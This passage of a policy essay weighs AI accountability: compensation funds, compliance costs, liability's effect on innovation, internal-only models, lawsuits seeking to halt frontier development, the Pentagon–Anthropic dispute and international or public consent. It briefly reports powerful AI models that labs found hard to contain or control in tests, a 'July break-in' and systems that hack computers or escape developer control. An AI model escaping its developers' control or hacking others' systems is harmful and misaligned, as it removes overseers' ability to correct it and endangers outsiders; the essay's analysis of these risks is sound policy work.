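The rule also has an economic rationale. Suppose translators lose $2 billion a year while their former clients save $3 billion. If the developer earned $1 billion from the service and owed the translators $2 billion, it would withdraw the service, even though the clients gained more than the translators lost. Damages are therefore a poor way to deal with lost jobs. The translators have a claim in fairness to some of the gains, but that is a reason to compensate them, not to deter the developer.

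Lost trust is different, because deterring it would be worthwhile. If fabricated recordings make people doubt genuine news, hardly anyone gains except the forgers. But a voter who sued over this in federal court would probably lack standing (the right to bring a case). Standing requires a concrete injury of her own, and a grievance shared equally by all citizens is usually not enough.

A public nuisance suit avoids the standing problem because the state can sue on behalf of everyone. Bonta has sued OpenAI this way over the July break-in, and Axios reports that some private suits against the company also allege a "dangerous public nuisance". A court can order the defendant to pay to repair the damage, and the paint manufacturers in the California lead case eventually agreed to pay $305 million. However, nobody has a comparable way to repair trust in the news, and a court might not accept that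 such trust is a public right like clean water. Nuisance law fits lost jobs even less well, because the public has no right to the survival of a particular occupation.

A levy can be charged even when no developer has done wrong. Weil, who used to campaign for a carbon tax, said on AXRP that taxes suit climate change because everybody contributes to it and a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. He prefers liability for AI because particular systems harm particular people, and a tax on model size would treat careful and careless developers alike. That is a good objection where care makes a difference, as it does with escaped agents. It is a weak one where people lose their jobs because a model works as intended, so by Weil's own reasoning a levy is the better choice there.

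The money could go into a compensation fund. Since 1988 the United States has paid people injured by certain vaccines from a fund supported by a small tax on each dose. Claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault, and for listed injuries that appear within a set time, they usually don't have to prove causation either. A 1% levy on AI revenue of $100 billion would raise $1 billion a year, enough to give 50,000 displaced workers $20,000 each.

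Deciding who qualifies for an AI fund would be harder than it is for vaccines. The closest precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme set up in 1962 that gave retraining and income support to workers who lost their jobs to imports. Officials had to decide whether imports had contributed importantly to each group of layoffs. The programme stopped taking new groups in July 2022 after Congress failed to renew it. An AI fund would raise the same disputes about causes, and freelance translators would have no layoff notice to prove that they had lost work.

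Developers could also pay a levy without explaining anything to the people whose work had disappeared. Legislators could also require them to publish which occupations customers were using the models to replace. The public could then question the companies about this information, and it would help the fund decide whom to pay.

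## Whether accountability slows useful AI development

Audits, lawsuits and reporting duties take up developers' time and money, so people who would benefit from a model may have to wait for it. Suppose a model that helps doctors diagnose cancer would save 2,000 lives a year. Delaying its release by six months for a safety review would lead to 1,000 preventable deaths, and none of these cases would reach court because nobody could identify the victims. The economist Sam Peltzman argued similarly in 1973 that American rules requiring proof that a drug works had deterred companies from developing new ones.

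The Trump administration largely shares this worry. At a summit in Paris in 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), which criticizes this view, also quotes Google's complaint to the administration that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". Representative Jodey Arrington, a Texas Republican, would err on the side of innovation (Foxhall and Dey, 2026, *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says*). Some opponents of heavy regulation would accept light rules. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that a Congress eager to regulate and a president ready to veto could agree on rules that address the main concerns.

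Critics also say that accountability protects large companies from small ones, since a start-up may have to do the same paperwork as Google. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that some of Trump's allies in venture capital see the leading developers' safety warnings as a ploy to lock in favourable rules. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to California's SB 53 while Anthropic praised it, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. But established companies also opposed the bill, through trade groups such as the Business Software Alliance (2025).

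### What compliance costs

The Future Society, a non-profit that favours regulation, has estimated what the EU's AI Act would cost developers of general-purpose models. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) puts the cost at about €820,000 for a model trained with 10²⁴ computing operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10²⁶, which is 1.34% and 0.07% of the investment in each model. The larger model needs about 33 times the investment, but complying costs less than twice as much. The critics are therefore right that the costs are mostly fixed, though €820,000 is unlikely to stop a company that can invest €60 million in a model.

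The estimate is rough. It assumes that five extra staff would need three months to test the smaller model, and it applies to a 2023 draft of the Act, not the final text. The investment includes chips that a developer can reuse for other models, which makes the percentages look smaller. If only a quarter of the investment were attributed to the smaller model, its compliance cost would be 5.4%. The estimate also leaves out the cost of a late release, which could be much larger than the staff cost.

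*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites much higher estimates of up to €400,000 for a single system, or 17% of development costs. These upper limits come from the debate over "high-risk" applications such as hiring software, not frontier models. A €400,000 bill would burden a small maker of hiring software far more than a €1.4 million bill would burden OpenAI. The European Commission has partly accepted this point. In November 2025 it proposed simpler documentation for more small and medium-sized companies, which Eunews (2025) reports would save at least €225 million a year. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a larger saving of up to €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers a whole package of digital rules and can't be used to estimate the cost of the AI Act.

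The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) analyzed an earlier version of SB 53 and estimated its costs to the state, including about $2 million a year for eight staff at the California Department of Justice, but not its costs to developers. The closest official estimate for companies is for a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden for developers of advanced models. The department expected up to 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on it, or about 333 hours each.

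Trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, called that far too low. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) gives only one dollar estimate from industry, in which the head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. Even the higher figure is under 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue at which SB 53's heaviest duties begin. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours needed in the first year. Their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140, which mostly shows how uncertain such estimates are.

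SB 53 is probably inexpensive for large developers because it requires little that they weren't already doing. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) similarly finds, using an economic model, that a minimum standard below the level of safety companies would choose anyway changes nothing, while an overly strict one may drive an AI model's supplier out of the market.

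No good study has yet examined whether AI laws have delayed releases or moved investment. Apple and Meta held back some AI features in Europe in 2024, but they blamed competition and privacy law. Enforcement of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began too recently to provide much evidence. A few enormous deals also dominate investment figures, so the effect of a single deal could be mistaken for the effect of a new law. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) finds that such deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide. Computing infrastructure received 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025 by one count, but 28% when the count included only EU member states.

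### What lawsuits did to other industries

Economists know more about the effects of liability, which can discourage invention but also encourage companies to design safer products. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that at the average level of liability costs, liability increased American manufacturers' research spending, relative to the size of the business, by 15%. At very high levels, it reduced research. They compared companies with one another, using data from 1980 to 1984, so some of the link may run the other way, because inventive companies sell newer products, which insurers may charge more to cover.

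Liability seriously harmed innovation in medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its products, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. DuPont and other large suppliers then began to withdraw from the implant market because it brought them too little revenue to justify the risk. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, excluding the jaw and breast implants that had led to the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others.

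Galasso and Luo also compared American companies with foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers, to check whether patients had lost interest in implants. American companies' implant patents fell significantly relative to those of foreign companies. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making an implant, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they did not subtract the injuries that some of those devices would have caused.

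Lawsuits against device makers did less damage. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020. During major litigation over one type of device, a company was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device of that type. Its work on other types did not suffer, new products returned soon after the litigation ended, and devices introduced during and after it were safer. That slowdown may be tolerable in medicine, but the litigation lasted about seven years on average, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed.

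### Open-weight developers

An open-weight developer is in a similar position to DuPont. It publishes a model's trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and change the model. The developer can't see how people use their copies, recall them or stop anyone from removing the safeguards. Galasso and Luo think the implant problem could recur in AI, where large suppliers serve many start-ups that would go bankrupt if they lost a big lawsuit. The victims would then sue the supplier. An open-weight developer has even less reason to accept this risk than DuPont had, because it may earn nothing from a download.

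An exemption like the one Congress passed in 1998 for suppliers of medical implant materials would remove much of the legal risk for open-weight developers. If a start-up built a badly designed medical assistant on an open model, patients could sue the start-up but not the model's developer. However, some models, unlike implant materials, can help people attack a hospital's computers, and the developer can prevent such an attack only before publishing the model. It would therefore be reasonable to exempt open-weight developers from liability for other people's products but still hold them responsible for failing to test for dangerous abilities before release.

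### The race with China

Republicans in Washington often argue that strict rules would hand the lead in AI to China. According to Basu, Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI wins." His former AI adviser David Sacks warned in June that the United States could lose its lead of six to nine months if it overregulates (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). The Texas congressman Brian Babin made a similar case in *Trump sees the China threat* (Babin, 2026). Roll Call reports that Senator Joni Ernst said at Hawley's September hearing, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China." OpenAI told the government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

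Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, points out that this argument depends on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first adds more security than rushing removes. On one popular chatbot ranking, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 9.3% in January 2024 but by only 1.7% in February 2025. American private investment in AI was about twelve times China's in 2024. No federal law restrained frontier developers while the gap narrowed, so regulation can hardly explain the change.

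Abiri concludes that a lead measured in months is not worth permanent risks. But a short lead also makes each month of delay matter more. If Sacks is right, the 90-day wait between models that Amodei has suggested would use up a third to a half of the American lead, unless Chinese developers had to wait too. A few hundred hours of paperwork would not use up that much of it. The China argument is therefore much stronger against rules that make developers wait than against disclosure, or audits done while development continues.

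The argument also tends to assume that China leaves its own developers alone. In January 2025 Sacks complained that Biden had restrained American companies without asking whether China would do the same, and added, "Obviously not." In fact, China's rules for generative AI had been in force since August 2023. They apply to services for the Chinese public and require providers to:

- pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch, if the service could influence public opinion;
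- keep content in line with "core socialist values" and remove illegal material;
- use lawful sources of training data;
- explain their data and algorithms to officials who inspect them.

Chinese media blamed China's 2023 rules for delaying Baidu's chatbot ERNIE by about six months. Approvals then came faster, with more than 40 models cleared in the six months to January 2024 and 346 services registered by March 2025. Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American ones during the same period, so review before release clearly doesn't stop progress, though they might have advanced faster without it.

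However, China's rules are a poor guide to how American safety rules would affect AI development. They mainly govern what chatbots tell the public and exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they would not have required approval for a test like OpenAI's in July. They also make developers answer to the Chinese state, and the people affected have little opportunity to question either the developers or the state.

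The third assumption, that faster development brings security, is doubtful if a model could be stolen, because a theft could erase a nine-month lead in a day. A rule that makes developers protect their models from theft may therefore help the United States stay ahead, even if it slows a release.

### Whether trust and insurance speed up adoption

Supporters of accountability reply that people adopt a technology sooner if they trust it. A hospital might be more willing to use an AI assistant if an auditor had checked it and an insurer would pay for its mistakes. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* asserts as a principle that precise rules strengthen both trust and competitiveness, but it does not measure the effect.

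The best support for the view that accountability can help useful development comes from outside AI. Galasso and Luo cite a 2020 study of coronary stents, the small tubes that keep arteries open, in which stricter testing encouraged adoption by reducing doubts about quality. Abiri cites a British scheme that let financial companies test new products under supervision. Participants' funding rose by 15%, but the regulator chose which companies took part, and supervised testing is much lighter than strict liability. Abiri also uses a survey of institutional investors as evidence about AI. In it, 57% wanted clear regulation, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

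There is no comparable evidence that accountability makes AI easier to insure, or that insurance increases the use of AI. Incident reports could give insurers some of the data they lack, but premiums would rise if the reports showed frequent accidents.

How much a review delays a product also depends on the regulator's resources. In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews. Abiri reports that the median review time fell from 26.6 months before the change to about 9.9 months since 2012. The EU AI Office has a small evaluation unit, so it would probably cause long delays if it had to approve every frontier model before release.

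### What would settle the matter

Europe's new product liability rules will soon provide a test of whether liability slows AI development, because they exempt non-commercial open-source software. If companies release fewer commercial open-weight models in Europe while non-commercial releases continue as before, liability will be a likely cause. Researchers would need to check that both kinds of release followed similar trends before the rules applied, as Galasso and Luo did with implants.

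Developers could settle much of the argument about delay by publishing when each model was ready, when they released it in each country and what caused any delay. Regulators could ask developers to record their hours spent on compliance. To test the claim about trust, a health service could give the same AI assistant to two randomly chosen groups of hospitals, provide an audit and insurance for only one group, and compare how much staff in each group used it.

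Even with precise figures on delay, researchers would have to estimate how much harm the rules had prevented to judge whether the delay was worthwhile. That estimate would require incident reports from before and after the rules took effect.

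## Who may permit or stop transformative AI

Comparing incidents before and after a new law works only for harms that happen often enough to count, which excludes a disaster that could happen only once. Transformative AI might cause such a disaster, so some people think its developers should need somebody's consent before they build it.

### Why answering afterwards may not be enough

Accountability comes after the event, so it requires a forum that still exists and can bring about consequences. After some outcomes, the forum can do nothing useful. A court can make a developer pay to rebuild a server, but it can't bring back the dead or retrieve a model that thieves have copied.

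A forum may also survive but lose its power. If one company's models ran a country's hospitals, banks and army, a judge who ordered the company to switch them off would do more damage than the offence had. In *Accountability in World Politics*, the political scientist Robert Keohane (2006) describes a similar problem with the strongest states, above all the United States, calling them "virtually immune from accountability if they refuse to accept it". A developer or government whose AI was far ahead of everyone else's might reach the same position.

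Asking for consent beforehand also delays the technology's benefits. Suppose transformative AI would bring benefits worth $5 trillion a year, a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, and a year of further safety work would halve the chance of catastrophe. Waiting a year is worthwhile if that chance is above 1%. Someone who puts it at 5% expects the wait to save $25 trillion, while someone who puts it at 0.1% expects it to save only $0.5 trillion, a tenth of its cost. Experts' estimates differ by more than this factor of 50, so whether to wait depends largely on whose estimate is used.

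The four main candidates are the developers, national governments, international bodies and the affected public. Grant and Keohane's delegation model considers who gave each of them its power, while the participation model considers whether the people affected have a say:

| Who decides | Delegation | Participation | Foreigners | Future people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Investors supply the money, but nobody authorised them to take risks for everyone | Only through custom and public pressure | No say, like most citizens | No say, though a company's mission may mention them |
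| National governments | The country's voters | Good for citizens of a democracy | No vote, even if they bear the same risk | No vote, though living voters may care about them |
| International bodies | Member governments | Indirect, and weak where governments are not elected | Represented if their government is a member | No say unless a treaty appoints somebody to speak for them |
| The affected public | People decide for themselves | Full, for those who can take part | Included only in a global process | Unable to take part |

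### The developers' freedom to build

In most countries people may do whatever the law doesn't forbid. Nobody needed a licence to invent the web, and an official asked to approve it in 1990 would have had little idea what it was for. Developers can also argue that they understand their technology best, and that if one of them stopped, its rivals would carry on.

This is a good default for inventions whose faults society can correct later, but a much weaker one for a technology whose faults society might not get a chance to correct. A company needs a licence before it can run a nuclear power station, because the public would be foolish to wait for an accident. The point about rivals is a reason to restrain all developers at once, not to let each of them decide.

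AI developers would have trouble agreeing to a joint pause themselves, since competition law usually forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A joint pause would be much safer for them legally if a government ordered or approved it.

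### Models that never reach a customer

Developers have the most freedom with models that only their own staff use. In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

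Keeping a model inside the company stops outsiders from using it to plan an attack. But most product law doesn't cover such a model, since the company supplies it to nobody, and the EU's AI Act may not cover it either. California's SB 53 requires reports on internal use but doesn't let the state forbid it. Negligence and hacking laws still apply, but usually only after somebody outside the company has been harmed.

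An internal model can affect outsiders without going on sale, as Hugging Face discovered in July. A company can also use its best model to help design a better one. If it did this three times before releasing anything, the public would learn about the first model only when the company already had the fourth.

Anthropic said in response to the Axios report that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could delay its releases. Both responses are sensible, but they leave the decision with the companies. To cover internal models, a law would have to apply from the start of a large training run or the first dangerous test result, rather than the first sale.

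### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, the four campaign groups that quoted Anthropic's insurance warning asked a court to take the decision away from the developers. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and its Foundation, and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco Superior Court. Former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin leads their legal team, which includes a lawyer from LASST, the group that sued OpenAI in September.

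The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems;
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them);
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
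- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

They also argue that these practices are a public nuisance. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want two court orders. One would stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the filing date. The other would stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable ones without human control.

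Much of the evidence comes from the defendants' own leaders. The complaint quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly", and Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". These statements will make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary. But a person can believe an activity is dangerous without admitting it is illegal, and some of these leaders have said that careful companies should build AI because careless ones will if they don't.

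An earlier case, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), shows some of the obstacles. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, tried to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company showed that it had adequate safety measures. A federal district judge in Hawaii dismissed his claims but let him revise most of them. She found that the harms he feared were too speculative, that they threatened him no more than any other resident, and that other companies would still have offered similar systems. She also cited a 2024 ruling that had reminded plaintiffs worried about AI that a court is not a forum for public debate.

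The new suit avoids some of these problems. The federal rules on who may sue don't bind California's courts. The groups are suing five of the leading developers together, so it is harder to object that an order would merely help a rival. They also say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the threat (Dino 2026, *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies*). LASST bases its right to sue on the same kind of claim.

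Proving that the companies broke the law will be harder. Hacking someone's computer can be a crime, but no American statute forbids building a more capable model. Courts can stop a nuisance before it begins, though they normally want proof that the harm is likely. MLex (2025) quotes OpenAI's argument in the Hawaii case that nuisance law doesn't cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product. The July break-in was an actual, concrete harm, but it is much better evidence for an order about containment than for one about all future models.

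The proposed orders would also be difficult to apply. A new model might be better at mathematics than the old one and worse at hacking, and the judge would have to decide whether that made it more capable. If the limit covered unreleased models, the judge would have to find out what models the companies had, and the order might still let them release models that frighten their own staff. The orders would not bind Chinese developers. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but the case for this particular injunction "considerably more difficult", which seems right.

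As of mid-November no court had ruled on the suit. The groups' legitimacy is also in question because nobody elected them. Keohane complained in 2006 that campaign groups claiming to speak for the world's poor mostly represented professional elites in rich countries. A judge would at least make the decision, but a San Francisco Superior Court judge answers to the voters of one county.

Some states have asked for less. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida wants a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a request that was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued the company in October. They want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values.

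Florida's request is easier to grant because it sets a condition that OpenAI could meet. The eight states' condition might amount to a ban, since nobody knows how to prove that a model shares human values or whose values those should be.

### The case for national governments

An elected government has a much better claim than a county judge to decide for a whole country. It can compel a company to obey, compensate people who lose out from its decision, and change that decision if it turns out to be wrong. Voters can remove the government if they disagree.

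A government could exercise this power through licences. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety rules. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing body that September. If developers needed a licence before training a model, licensing would also cover models used only inside the company. But officials would have to judge a model that did not yet exist, using predictions supplied mainly by the company that wanted to build it.

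Winning an election is also weak evidence that voters consent to transformative AI, because they vote on taxes, immigration and much else at the same time. A government is not a neutral regulator either, because it wants to use the technology itself.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company's terms for national security customers barred the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to agree to such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared the use of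 Claude in the department's systems a supply-chain risk, and the department soon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

Amodei argued that current models are too unreliable to control weapons without a human, and that mass surveillance of citizens is incompatible with democracy. The Pentagon held that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. It also feared what Anthropic might do to a model the military had come to rely on.

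The department had issued two designations against Anthropic under different laws, so the company challenged them in two courts. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. By that standard, almost any AI developer could be a risk, since they all update their models.

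The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

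The ruling still stood in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Under the delegation model, the Pentagon has a better claim than Anthropic to decide how the military uses AI, because Americans elected the president who appointed Hegseth and did not elect Amodei. Even people who like Anthropic's two limits might not want a supplier to set limits they dislike. But the department could have respected that principle by buying from someone else. It went further by restricting what other contractors could use in their work for the Pentagon, which made refusal expensive for Anthropic and warned its competitors against refusing.

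Anthropic has a slightly stronger case under the participation model, because its limits protected people who might be watched and who took no part in the negotiations. But the surveillance limit covered only Americans, and neither side represented foreigners, who are more likely than Americans to be targets of the US military.

This government used its power to remove limits on a model rather than to add them, which is worrying for anyone who wants governments to decide on transformative AI. A licensing agency under the same president could make "any lawful use" a condition of the licence. Congress could make licensing safer by passing a law that keeps the agency independent of the military and lets companies challenge its decisions in court before they take effect.

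### Public ownership

A government could also build transformative AI itself. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence before China. Public ownership can also be peaceful. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an openly documented language model built with public money, though it is much weaker than the leading commercial models.

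A public owner has no shareholders demanding an early release, can share the profits with people who lose their jobs, and could stop a project without going bankrupt. These advantages apply to a project like Apertus, which publishes its data and methods. A secret military project would lose most of them, because voters wouldn't know enough to judge it. The same government would build, inspect and use the model, and courts tend to defer to the executive on national security. After the Pentagon dispute, it is hard to be confident that public ownership would lead to more restraint than private ownership.

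### An international authority

An escaped or stolen model could harm people in any country, so no single government can consent on behalf of everyone at risk. An international body could also set the same limit for every country, which would answer the complaint that restraint only helps China.

OpenAI's leaders suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would eventually need an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The new body would inspect AI projects above a certain size, require audits and restrict what the projects could deploy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, has since drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*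 (2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the size of training runs and tracked the specialised chips that training requires.

The IAEA has been better at detecting violations than at stopping them. It can report a country to the UN Security Council, but it cannot force the country to comply. In 1992, its inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

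This weakness would matter even more for AI, because the United States and China can both veto the Security Council's decisions, and the leading developers are in those two countries. An authority could probably restrain everyone except those two states, which most need restraining. It would depend on both of them wanting the limit, as the Soviet Union and the United States wanted some limits on nuclear weapons. Inspectors could count chips in large data centres fairly reliably, but the authority would have to keep lowering its cap on chips as better algorithms let developers do more with the same number.

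Like the World Bank, such an authority would answer mainly to governments and not to the people affected. Keohane would still rather have institutions that limit abuses of power than none at all, since a global democracy is out of reach. Even an authority that could only verify a pause would make it easier for rivals to trust each other.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The remaining candidate is the public. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon.

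The second condition goes further than most safety proposals because it would let the public refuse a superintelligence that every expert considered safe. People might reasonably refuse if they expected it to take away their work or their influence over government. But the statement is only a couple of lines long and doesn't specify how to measure buy-in, how strong it has to be or which public counts.

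Polls give a rough idea of American opinion:

| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% favoured fast, unregulated development |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development is slower, or develop as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% chose the rules; 9% chose speed |

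Polls of this size have a sampling error of only about two percentage points, but their wording could easily shift the results by more. The 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI after proof of safety with people who would never accept it. Few respondents will object to waiting until something is "proven safe", and proof may be impossible. Gallup's question is fairer because it mentions a drawback, though slower development is a mild one compared with losing a cure or falling behind China. Both polls were conducted before the July break-in and only in the United States.

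### Consent from foreigners and future people

A referendum can give consent, but a poll can't because nobody has to obey it. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. The government accepted the result, and the station never opened. The vote was close and the voters were not engineers, but few Austrians today regard the decision as illegitimate.

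Austrians had no vote, however, on the Temelín nuclear station, which opened in 2000 about 50 kilometres away in the Czech Republic. They protested and blocked border crossings, but Temelín is still running. An American referendum on transformative AI would put most of the world in the same position. Keohane doubts that a global public could decide instead. It would need rules about who may take part and on what questions, and its members would need some sense of a common fate. Landemore's proposed global assembly would supply such rules, but not the sense of a common fate.

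Permission cannot depend on every individual's consent, because one person's refusal would stop everyone else. Any workable process therefore lets some people impose a risk on others who refused it. This is easier to defend when the losing side can try again at the next vote, but an irreversible decision removes that chance. It would be reasonable to require a majority of two-thirds or more to permit transformative AI, and a simple majority to stop it.

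Future people can't take part in any process, though they may have the most at stake. Some countries appoint someone to speak for them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who reviews and criticises public bodies but cannot veto what they do. Germany's constitutional court went a little further in 2021, when it struck down part of a climate law for leaving too much of the emissions cuts until after 2030. The successful claimants were young people already alive, and the court did not recognise individual rights for the unborn. It also heard complaints from people in Bangladesh and Nepal, but rejected them.

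Somebody appointed to speak for future people would not necessarily oppose transformative AI. Future people would lose everything in an extinction, but they would also be worse off if excessive caution left them with diseases that AI could have cured. The best argument for caution on their behalf is that they could lift a ban they disliked but could not reverse a catastrophe. However, deaths from curable diseases while the ban lasts would also be irreversible, and the people who would die can vote now.
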